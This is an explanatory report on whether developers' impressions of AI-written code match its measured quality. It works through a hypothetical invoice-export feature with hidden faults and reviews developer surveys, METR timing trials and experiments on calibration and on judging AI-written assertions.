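# Do developers' impressions of AI-written code match its measured quality?

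## What developers see when AI writes code, and what they do not

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes or edits source code at a developer's request. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) sorts these tools into three generations. GitHub Copilot, released in October 2021, completed the line or function a developer was typing. With ChatGPT, released in November 2022, developers could ask for code in ordinary language and get whole functions back. The newest generation is coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Given a task, a coding agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and revises its work with little human input.

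Developers who use AI coding tools often report that a tool "one-shotted" a feature, meaning that it produced the feature from a single request and the developer accepted the result without corrections. Such a report can be accurate about what the developer saw. Whether it matches the code's measured quality depends on how much of that quality the developer could see.

### From request to accepted change

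Suppose a small firm runs a billing website where customers log in to view their invoices. A developer there asks a coding agent to add a button that exports a customer's invoices to a spreadsheet.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent of this kind gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, repeating these steps until the task is complete. To add the invoice export, it searches the project for the code that lists invoices, writes an export function and a button, runs the project's tests, reads any error messages and edits again. The developer can interrupt at any point with a correction. If she never needs to, the result counts as a one-shot, even if the agent's first three versions crashed and it had to fix them itself.

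The developer logs in as a test customer, Northside Bakery, and clicks the export button. A file downloads with the bakery's four invoices in tidy rows. When she tells her colleagues that the agent one-shotted the export, she is reporting that the feature ran that day on the cases she tried, which covered one customer, four invoices and one login.

The wording of the request matters too. In *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, Hanselman (2026) points out how much of the design the word "Minecraft" conveys when somebody boasts of a one-shot Minecraft, and suggests asking for the same game without the name. "Export to a spreadsheet" is a little like that, because thousands of programs have such a button. A model can supply most of the design from its training, but it cannot get the firm's own rules that way.

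To add the code to the product, the developer opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes submitted for review before they join the project. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, automated checks run on the proposal, colleagues discuss it line by line, the author updates it, and somebody merges it. A maintainer is the person who decides which changes a project accepts.

In code review, a person other than the author reads the change. Google requires this for nearly every change. A colleague checks that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase and someone with proven command of the programming language's style must also approve it, though one person often fills all these roles. Many companies review less strictly, and a developer working alone may have no reviewer, in which case she decides what to release based on her own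 impression of the code.

Suppose that the export contains three faults, and that the demonstration exposed none of them.

### A comma in a customer's name

The button produces a CSV file, a plain text format with one line per invoice and a comma between columns. One of the bakery's lines and one from a real customer look like this:

```
3107,Northside Bakery,480.00
3108,Reyes, Holt and Partners,1250.00
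```

A spreadsheet program splits the second line into four columns instead of three. "Holt and Partners" lands in the amount column, the 1,250.00 moves into a column without a heading, and the amount column totals zero. *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files* (Shafranovich, 2005) gives the usual fix, putting double quotes around any field that contains a comma. It also notes that CSV has no formal specification, so the right output depends partly on the program that opens the file.

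This is a correctness fault. ISO 25010, the international standard for software quality, defines correctness as a product's capability "to provide accurate results when used by intended users". The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), also ties a product's functions to users' "stated and implied needs". The developer never mentioned commas, but a file that Reyes, Holt and Partners could read was an implied need.

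Any request leaves much unstated, and a model has to fill the gaps. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, warn that a model may do this without clarification from the user, turning an ambiguity in the request directly into program behaviour. One of their experimental tasks called for a function that suggests meeting times within "typical working hours" without defining those hours.

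A test would expose the comma fault in less than a second, before release. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. But somebody has to think of testing a name that contains a comma. *Testing Code*, by Ames, Ivančić and colleagues, treats overlooked edge cases (unusual inputs the author did not consider) as inevitable however careful the engineers are, so the fault is hardly peculiar to AI. An AI agent, though, may write the code and the tests from the same reading of the request, and then the tests miss the same case. Without the right test, the fault will go unnoticed until the first customer with a comma in its name clicks the button, which could happen within an hour of release or months later.

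For a stricter measure, researchers use hidden tests, which are automated checks of a program's behaviour that its author, human or AI, could not see while writing it. In an experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, 72 participants each wrote a small Python program with the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. They also wrote at least five tests of their own and confirmed that their code passed them. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program, and one of the 72 programs passed them all. The researchers based the hidden tests partly on what they considered plausible rules for the task, so a failure can mean that the program's author and the researchers made different assumptions about something the task left unspecified. The result still fairly represents real software, where customers also have rules in mind that nobody wrote down.

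Participants predicted their hidden-test results before seeing them. From such a prediction comes the calibration gap, in percentage points:

*calibration gap = predicted success rate − measured success rate*

A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

### Another customer's invoices

When a customer clicks the export button, the browser sends the server an address that ends in a customer number, say 118. The server checks that the user has logged in, but not that the user is customer 118. Anyone with an account can change the number to 119 and download another firm's invoices.

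ISO 25010, as reprinted by the Indian standards body BIS (2024), defines security as a product's capability to defend against attack and to protect data so that people and other products have only the access they are authorised to have. The relevant part here is confidentiality, which means that only those with authorisation can access the data.

Clicking the button doesn't reveal this fault. When the developer logs in as Northside Bakery, she gets Northside Bakery's invoices, the same file that correct code would give her. To expose the fault before release, a test must log in as one customer, request another's invoices and check that the program refuses. A request for a button doesn't include what Onagh and Nayebi call "negative requirements", meaning behaviour that a program must not exhibit.

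A reviewer might catch the fault at the pull request, but would have to notice that a line of code is missing. Static analysis, which automatically inspects source code for likely faults without running it, might also catch it. IEEE's *Static Analysis* contrasts reasoning about all possible executions of a program with watching a single run. The developer's demonstration was a single run, so static analysis in principle covers the cases she never tried.

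In practice, almost all of the static analysers used at Google examine one function at a time, according to its engineers. Such an analyser cannot detect whether another function contains the ownership check, and the rule that customers may see only their own invoices may not appear in the code at all. A clean report from a static analyser is therefore weak evidence that this export is safe.

If nobody finds the hole before release, a curious customer or an attacker may find it later, or it may stay open unnoticed for years. The server's records would show only ordinary downloads by logged-in users.

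### The same code in three places

The export has to print dates and amounts in the firm's house style. The agent wrote three working copies of the code for this, one for single invoices, one for a whole month's invoices and one for the on-screen preview.

This fault concerns maintainability. ISO 25010, as reprinted by BIS, defines maintainability as the capability of a product "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency", and divides it into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. In the definition Borg and colleagues use, modifications are meant to improve the product, correct it, or adapt it to a new environment or new requirements. The intended maintainer is often not the author, and when an agent has written the code, even the developer who asked for it is new to it.

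Nothing goes wrong until the firm starts to bill in euros. The developer who makes the change corrects two of the copies but misses the third, so the preview still shows a pound sign in front of euro amounts. The maintainability problem has now caused a bug, months after the demonstration, and the bug may well be attributed to someone else.

Unlike the flaw that exposes other customers' invoices, the copies are visible to anyone who reads the code. They are a standard example of a code smell, which Bergmann (2026), in *Code smells, explained*, defines by quoting the programmer Martin Fowler: "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the system". Real Python's *code smell* lists the same logic in several files among its examples and adds that a smell is not a bug in itself. A static analyser that looks for duplicates could flag the copies within minutes, and a reviewer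 could also catch them at the pull request. Code owners at Google are supposed to ask at that point whether the code will be easy to maintain and whether it adds to their technical debt.

Technical debt means design or code choices that save effort now but make later changes harder. Taking it on is not always a mistake. If the firm drops the export next month, nobody will have to maintain the three copies.

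Researchers often measure code's complexity by its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. In a diagram of a function with *n* points for the steps and *e* arrows showing which step can follow which, this number is *e* − *n* + 2. A function without branches scores 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. More branches give a maintainer more cases to understand and test.

The number is easy to compute, but it is also easy to misread because it can rise when code improves. If the faulty export function has no branches, its score is 1. The developer repairs it by adding one "if" that refuses customers who ask for someone else's invoices and another that puts quotes around names with commas. The function is now much better, but its score has risen to 3. The score also does not measure duplication, so each function with one of the three copies of the formatting code scores the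 same as it would if the other copies did not exist.

### Four questions about one feature

The developer is pleased with the tool, and the export took her twenty minutes instead of most of a day. Both facts remain true after somebody discovers all three faults. Developer satisfaction, development speed, code correctness and ease of later changes are four separate matters, and people who argue about AI-written code often use evidence about one to draw conclusions about another.

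Established frameworks treat satisfaction and code quality separately. Borg and colleagues draw on SPACE, a 2021 framework that divides developer productivity into five dimensions. Three of these are satisfaction, efficiency, and performance, which includes whether the code reliably did what it was supposed to do. ISO 25010 models product quality without user satisfaction, which it leaves to a companion standard on quality in use.

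Surveys and timed trials give conflicting results on speed, although it looks like the easiest of the four to settle. Part of the difficulty is deciding when to stop timing. The invoice export took twenty minutes up to the demonstration, longer up to the merge, and longer still if the count includes the morning somebody spent on the complaint from Reyes, Holt and Partners.

The time developers save by writing code with AI does not show how easy that code will be to change later. In an experiment that Borg and colleagues ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common, developers who used an AI assistant to add a feature took about 31% less time at the median. Other developers then extended the code without AI, and the researchers found no significant difference in completion time between those working on AI-assisted code and those working on code written without AI. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and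 Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks across correctness, security, maintainability and complexity.

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Asking developers is the right way to find out whether they are satisfied, and timing them is enough to measure speed if everyone agrees on what counts as finished. Checking correctness and security requires trying inputs and attacks that the author did not have in mind. How hard the code is to change takes the longest to measure, because someone has to change it later, preferably someone who did not work on the original.

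## What developers report about quality and speed

Much of what people believe about AI-written code comes from surveys of developers. Self-reports are also the most common evidence on productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of how two coding agents spread inside Microsoft. The survey answers are less positive than talk of features built from a single prompt suggests. Most developers like the tools, but few would rely on them for important decisions, and estimates of the time saved vary widely from year to year.

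### Liking the tools and trusting their output

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses. Of those who answered the question about using AI tools in their work, 62% were favourable and about 22% unfavourable. Among daily users, 71% were favourable, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Many of them now use coding agents, most often Claude Code or GitHub Copilot, so these opinions are about fairly recent tools.

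A separate question concerned trust in the tools' output. The 14,304 people who answered it, fewer than half of all respondents, each chose one option:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
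| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The most popular answer depends heavily on what a developer considers easy to verify. In the invoice example, the developer could easily verify that the button downloaded a file, but she did not think to test whether one customer could download another's invoices. She could honestly have chosen the first answer in the table and still released the code with all three faults.

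Stack Overflow calls the rise in trust from 31% in 2025 to 87% a year later a huge increase, but the two figures aren't very comparable. The 87% combines the four answers that express some trust, including trust only with low-risk work. The 2025 headline figures concerned trust in the accuracy of AI output, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* put the trusting share at 33%, down from 43% in 2024. Some people who trust AI only with low-risk work might well have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy. Trust may have risen, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures.

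In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Answers that were "almost right" drew complaints from 66%, and 45% complained about the time they spent debugging AI-written code. The Decoder noted that the share with a positive view of AI tools had dropped to 60%, from above 70% in 2023 and 2024. Yet 84% used the tools or planned to, a contrast that Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) described in its opening line. The survey ran from May 29 to June 23, 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), so it reflects the models of that spring and earlier.

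Developers can only complain that code is "almost right" if they notice the remaining error. If an export mangles names that contain commas, a developer who never tries such a name will think the code is right. The 66% figure therefore shows that many developers catch some faults, but not how many they miss.

Both surveys also have a sampling problem. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, since frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. This bias matters more each year. Stack Overflow reports that in 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions. Developers who now ask an AI most of their questions may hardly visit at all, and their views could be more favourable than the average respondent's.

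Stack Overflow has a commercial interest here too. It sells a knowledge product for companies' AI systems and licenses its archive of answers to AI developers, advertising the archive as a way to improve AI performance and trust. One of its 2026 findings is that 93% of respondents consider it at least somewhat important for an AI answer to cite its sources. This finding may be accurate, but it also suits Stack Overflow's business of selling source material.

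### Hours saved per week

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries in 2025. Of the developers, 99% said AI saved them time, and 68% said it saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, the share reporting ten or more hours had dropped to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives 25%, possibly because of rounding.

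The tools did not get worse in that year. Nor did developers stop finding them fast: Inside IT reports that 87% of the 2026 respondents agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster. But 65% also reported extra work reviewing AI-written code, and about half said that searching for information and sitting in meetings slowed them down. Atlassian's explanation is that friction elsewhere in the process eats up the time saved at the keyboard. Only 28% of developers told it that they had noticeably less friction than before AI. (Inside IT turns this round and reports that 72% have more friction, which looks like a misreading, since the other 72% would include everyone who noticed no change.)

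Friction probably accounts for part of the drop, but there are other possible causes. The 2026 survey reached a smaller group, just over 1,100 developers and 400 managers, and the mix of people may have differed. It is also hard for developers to say how many hours AI saved them last week, because they have to imagine the same week without it, and someone who has worked with an agent for a year may no longer remember what that was like. The earlier figures changed just as sharply. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that 38% of developers saved any time in 2024, against 99% in 2025. Actual working hours probably did not change as abruptly as these answers did.

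Employers may also influence the answers. In the 2026 survey, 60% of staff said that their company treats AI use as a sign of productivity, which gives them some reason to speak well of the tools. Only 42% of managers thought they were measuring the right thing to show gains from AI. Managers also reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

Atlassian sells an AI coding tool, Rovo Dev, as well as software for planning and documentation. Large time savings would help it sell the coding tool. The 2026 result, that writing code faster achieves little while the rest of the process is slow, would help it sell the planning software. Because either result could help its sales, it is hard to say in which direction the company would be biased.

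### Setting answers beside activity logs

Checking what developers say against a record of what they did would improve the evidence, but this is difficult even inside a single firm. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) draws on a survey that about 8,000 engineers at one company completed. Its researchers considered direct measures, such as how often engineers accepted an assistant's suggestions, but could not obtain them reliably for everyone. The engineers also decided whether the AI questions were relevant to them, which may have left out people who had tried the tools and given up.

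*Evolving with AI*, a study from January 2026, combines a survey of developers with logs of their activity. In the survey, 48.4% said the quality of their code had risen, 9.7% said it had fallen, and about 42% reported neither.

Researchers can use logs of this kind to check a developer's claim that she writes more code since she got an assistant, by counting the characters added to her files. The logs are less useful for judging quality, because the same record can have different causes. If she deletes more code than before, she may be tidying up with the assistant's help or throwing away bad suggestions. If she starts the debugger less often, her code may have fewer faults, or she may be looking for them less. The editor would have recorded the invoice export as a burst of new lines, a successful run and no debugging, just as it would have recorded a flawless export. Logs can therefore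 support the 48.4% figure for how much code people produced, but somebody still has to test the code to find out whether it got better.

### Building by prompt

Some people write software with AI while hardly reading the code, which is usually called vibe coding. They describe what the program should do, run the result and ask for changes until it behaves as they hoped. Because they judge code mostly by running it, their impressions are the most vulnerable to the problem in the invoice example.

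Even so, when Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe reviewed practitioners' blogs, forum posts and technical reports, the most common view of vibe-coded software was that it was fast but flawed. That review was purely qualitative and did not measure how vibe coders' habits vary with programming experience, so the researchers followed up with a questionnaire in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026). They analysed answers from 162 vibe coders, split evenly between non-developers, novices and professionals. Participants used a five-point scale to rate statements about their motives, their experiences, the quality of the code and how they checked it.

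The three groups had broadly similar opinions of the code and all recognised its weaknesses, but they responded to those weaknesses differently. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. The only participants who admitted to never checking were non-developers. Less experienced participants were also more likely to respond to a fault by prompting again instead of debugging by hand, and had more trouble understanding the code when something broke. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap", meaning that people at every level know the code may be faulty, but the ability to find the faults comes with experience.

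A developer can agree that AI-written code is often flawed and still be sure that an export feature she has just seen work is fine. Survey answers about code in general therefore don't show how accurately developers judge the particular changes they accept, and measuring that would take a different experiment. The 45% figure is also self-reported, and "always check" could mean reading every line or just trying the feature twice.

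### Votes between two pieces of code

Developers also express their impressions by voting. In Copilot Arena, which worked inside a code editor, developers who paused while typing saw two suggested completions from different AI models, without the models' names. They pressed a key to accept the one they preferred, which counted as a vote.

To turn such votes into a ranking, researchers usually give each model a score and choose the scores that best fit the results. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

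*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

If two models have equal scores, voters are predicted to prefer each one 50% of the time. If one model leads by 1.1, voters are predicted to prefer it about 75% of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a high score means that voters preferred a model to its rivals and doesn't measure how often its code worked.

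Before voting, the developer sees the two snippets and the code around them, but she has not run either one and sees no test results. In a few seconds she can judge whether a suggestion fits what she was about to write, whether it looks complete, and perhaps whether it contains an obvious error. Votes like these have advantages over a questionnaire, because they come from people doing their own work and don't require anyone to remember last month or imagine a week without AI.

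But two models might each offer a line of code for the invoice export, one that writes the customer's name straight into the file and one that puts quotes around it first. A voter in a hurry could easily prefer the first line because it is shorter and looks less fussy, even though it fails on a name that contains a comma, such as "Reyes, Holt and Partners". If neither model adds the quotes, one of them still wins the vote, although both lines fail.

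### Felt speed against a clock

Developers' claims about speed are easier to check than their claims about quality, because researchers can time the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials that timed developers' work (METR, 2026).

The first ran from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, from projects they already worked on. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. Otherwise, developers might have used AI mainly for the easy tasks, which would have made it seem faster than it was. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old.

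Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The gap between belief and measurement was 39 percentage points, which METR (2026) later described as roughly 40.

The 19% slowdown is an estimate from a small sample. Its confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 2% to a 39% slowdown, so it narrowly excludes zero.

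The gap between belief and measurement is more certain than the slowdown. Even if the work took only 2% longer, the low end of that interval, the developers' belief would have been off by more than 20 points. They were experienced people judging work they had just done on projects they knew. It isn't clear why they were so far off. They may have judged by effort instead of time, since waiting for a model is less tiring than writing the code.

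At minimum, the trial shows that developers can believe AI made them faster when it slowed them down, so felt speed is no substitute for timing. A trial of 16 people working on mature projects with early-2025 tools cannot establish that AI slows developers down in general. Someone who knows a codebase well has less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer does. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* reviews other controlled experiments, most of which found faster work with AI, while a few found no significant difference. The experiment by Borg and colleagues also found that AI saved time.

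The trial also did not measure the quality of the code, so its headline figure does not reflect how reliable the AI-assisted changes were.

### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It recruited 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and younger ones. METR again randomly chose which tasks allowed AI.

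| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Still, the estimate for the returning developers moved from clearly slower to probably faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, mistakenly describes this estimate as "essentially unchanged".

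METR considers the new data very weak evidence for how much AI sped developers up, because of which developers stayed out of the trial and which tasks developers withheld from it. Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. More and more developers refused, even though METR was paying them to work on tasks they chose themselves, so those most convinced of AI's value were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from joining.

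Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

A trial can miss a large speedup if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has two tasks. One takes four hours with or without AI, and the other takes two hours with AI and twenty without. If she submits both, the trial can show that AI cuts her total from 24 hours to 6. If she withholds the second task, it will show no difference, even if she records her times accurately.

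Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the true speedup. It adds that the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whose experience is of most interest.

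Coding agents also made it hard to decide how long a task took. A developer may start an agent on one task and turn to something else while it works. If she runs two tasks at once for three hours and records three hours for each, she reports six hours of work. If she records only the time she spent typing instructions, she leaves out the waiting. METR found the recorded times unreliable for developers who worked this way.

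The finished work was not always comparable either. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. A developer who finishes sooner but skips the tests may have saved time or only postponed the work. Completion times also don't capture the benefit when AI helps a developer add tests she would never have written by hand, but the task takes as long as before.

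In early 2026, METR thought developers were probably more sped up by AI than they had been a year earlier, based on the numbers and on conversations with participants. This is reasonable, and stronger tools since then make it more plausible, but it relies partly on developers' own reports of their speed, which proved unreliable in the first trial.

### Estimating the speedup without a trial

Since trials without AI were becoming hard to run, METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from the records that a coding agent leaves behind. It took 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 and calculated

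*time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI*

It measured the time with AI by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. For the time without AI, it used OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate, from a shortened transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded.

The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits on the real gain. In most of the 34 cases that staff checked, GPT-5's estimate of the time without AI was longer than the human estimate. People also choose AI for the jobs it does well, and spend part of the day on other things. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings does 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day,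 an overall gain of a factor of 2.5. Counting windows probably also overstates the gain, because half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing would not be counted.

The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once. This suggests that both of METR's trials, which timed tasks one by one, could miss a gain from running tasks in parallel. The person may also have used the extra agents for less important jobs.

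When METR asked several of the seven to estimate their own time savings over a few days, every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts. So developers' estimates are not always higher than measured figures. But the transcript figure was itself a model's guess, and the developers were METR staff who knew all about the first trial.

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different wordings, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher than those for value, because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even though they matter little. For example, a researcher may use AI to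 make an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but hardly need it.

METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. They may also have had different work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

The sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR checked whether each person's answers agreed with one another and removed only 3% for poor quality. This consistency suggests that people answered carefully, but not that their answers were accurate. The developers in the first trial also gave consistent but inaccurate estimates, forecasting a 24% time saving and then reporting 20%.

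Seven respondents reported that the value of their work had increased tenfold or more in answer to at least two of the three questions. Two of them had published work that METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

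## How accurately developers judge a particular piece of AI-written code

To measure how accurately a developer judges a piece of code, researchers need both her judgment and an independent check of that code. Two experiments from 2026 collected both. In the first, people predicted how their own AI-assisted programs would do on hidden tests. In the second, they judged whether short pieces of AI-written code were correct. In both experiments, people trusted faulty code too much, but some groups in the first also underrated code that was fairly good.

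### Predicting a hidden-test score

Onagh and Nayebi gave each of their 72 participants one of two small Python tasks, either the meeting-time function or a function that decides whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. Both task descriptions left out rules. For example, the second doesn't mention whether two requests may share a resource.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 24, balanced for Python skill and familiarity with AI tools. The groups differed in how much they had to write down before using ChatGPT. The first group could start prompting at once. The second filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third filled in a longer template that also asked for edge cases, tie-breaking rules, things the program must never do, and invariants, which are properties that must hold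 every time the program runs. For the meeting function, an invariant might be that no suggested time overlaps an existing meeting.

Participants gave their predictions on a five-point scale. Each point stood for a range of percentages, and the researchers took its midpoint as the prediction. With five equal ranges, the midpoints are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

The first group's programs failed 21.54 of the 33 tests on average and passed the other 11.46, so

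*measured success rate = 11.46 / 33 = 34.7%*

The group's average answer on the five-point scale was 3.38, which converts to

*predicted success rate = 10 + 20 × (3.38 − 1) = 57.6%*

*calibration gap = 57.6 − 34.7 = +22.9 percentage points*

Onagh and Nayebi report 22.78, and rounding explains the small difference. The table gives their figures for all three groups, with each prediction calculated by adding the reported gap to the pass rate.

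| Written before prompting | Tests failed, of 33 | Pass rate | Predicted | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.54 | 34.7% | 57.5% | +22.8 |
| Short template | 19.67 | 40.4% | 46.0% | +5.7 |
| Detailed template | 11.38 | 65.5% | 43.3% | −22.2 |

The first group's programs had all passed their authors' own tests, but they failed almost two thirds of the researchers' tests.

Next, the researchers changed the requirements. In one task, meetings on Fridays could no longer start after 15:00, and in the other, at least one resource had to stay free. Participants revised their programs and predicted again, without any feedback on the first attempt. The first group's gap stayed at +23 points. The second group's gap moved from +6 to −17 because its programs improved much more than its members expected. On the five-point scale, its measured score rose from 2.55 to 3.96, while its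 predictions rose only from 2.77 to 3.30. The third group was still underconfident, by 18 points.

### Did detailed specifications make people better judges?

In Onagh and Nayebi's study, the first group's predictions were on average 23 points too high and the third group's were 22 points too low. That difference of about 45 points is far more than chance would explain, so the detailed specifications clearly changed calibration. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that the specifications improved it, but the third group's average error was about as large as the first group's.

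Most of the 45-point difference came from the code. The third group's pass rate was 31 points higher than the first group's, and its predictions were 14 points lower. The third group had the best programs but expected the worst results. Perhaps the template made them think of many ways a program could fail without showing them how many their own programs had avoided.

Underconfidence often does less harm than overconfidence. A developer who doubts a correct invoice export may waste an hour on extra tests, while one who trusts a faulty export may lose a customer. The third group's caution could therefore be useful, but it doesn't show that they judged the code accurately, since a developer who distrusted all code equally would be cautious too.

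The second group's initial gap of +6 is an average of errors in both directions, so it does not show that its members judged the code well individually. For example, one guess that is 40 points too high and another that is 28 points too low average +6. The group also did not stay well calibrated after the requirements changed.

Part of the pattern may arise because people with little idea of their score choose something near the middle of the scale. If every participant had predicted 50%, the first group's gap would have been +15 and the third group's −16, about two thirds of what the researchers measured. The participants used GPT-4o, which is far behind the coding agents of late 2026. If people's predictions hardly respond to the quality of the code, a better model could turn overconfidence on small tasks like these into underconfidence without anyone becoming a better judge.

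Another objection is that some of the hidden tests enforced rules the task never stated, which probably widened the first group's gap. The tests also checked for missed constraints, broken invariants, wrong tie-breaks, edge cases and unsupported assumptions, which are nearly the same headings as in the detailed template. Filling in the template therefore gave the third group a preview of what the tests would cover, which could have raised both its scores and its caution. Still, a customer's unstated rules tend to fall under these headings too, so the template might help in real projects for the same reason.

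The evidence that detailed specifications led to better code is mixed. The third group failed 47% fewer tests than the first, and a simple comparison of the groups suggests that a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance. A statistical model that adjusts for the task estimated a 52% reduction, with a confidence interval from 7% to 76%. However, after a correction for the number of comparisons the researchers made, the p-value was 0.205, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in calibration between the two groups remained statistically significant after correction.

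Neither Python skill nor familiarity with AI tools had a clear effect on calibration. All participants had taken a course in requirements engineering, the practice of working out what a program must do, so they may have been better than most developers at noticing missing rules.

### Approving a wrong check

An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a stated condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that AI models write assertions along with code, so that a developer can review a short statement of what the code should do instead of reading all of it. This works only if developers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

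Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, could judge AI-written assertions. Each participant saw ten examples in an online survey. Each example paired a short function, which participants were to assume was correct, with an AI-written assertion about its result. Half of the assertions were wrong. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

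One of the functions takes a list of numbers and reports whether any two of them are closer together than a given threshold. An AI-written assertion for it, with the variables renamed, looks like this:

```
assert not result or any(
    abs(a - b) < threshold
    for a in numbers
    for b in numbers
    if a != b
)
```

It requires that if the function returns "yes", the list contains a pair of numbers closer than the threshold. The code compares every number with every number, including itself, and a number's distance from itself is always zero. The last condition is meant to exclude these self-comparisons. A careful reader will expect such a condition, and `a != b` looks like the right one.

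But `a != b` compares the numbers' values, when it should compare their positions in the list. In the list 2.0, 2.0, 9.0 with a threshold of 0.5, the first two numbers are zero apart, so the function correctly returns true. The assertion skips that pair because the values are equal, finds no other close pair, and stops a correct program with an error. The assertion works as intended on 2.0, 2.1, 9.0, so a reader who tries an ordinary list in her head will find nothing wrong. It also checks nothing when the function returns false.

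For this function, 17.6% of the participants who saw an incorrect assertion recognised it as incorrect, and 76.9% of those who saw a correct one recognised it as correct.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so their approval carried some information even though the overall 49% looks like guessing. If a developer with this record reviews 100 correct and 100 incorrect assertions, she accepts 74 + 51 = 125 of them. Of those, 59% are correct, compared with 50% if she had accepted everything. If 90% of the assertions are correct to begin with, about 93% of the ones she accepts are correct.

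Participants were sometimes too sceptical, apparently because some correct code looks wrong. For a function about matching parentheses, they caught 82% of the incorrect assertions but recognised only 18% of the correct ones.

Developers who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who rejected one took 123. Reading more slowly may have helped the developers who rejected it find the fault, or they may have spent the extra time confirming a suspicion. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud while judging assertions. Most of those who worked through a counterexample already suspected the assertion was wrong.

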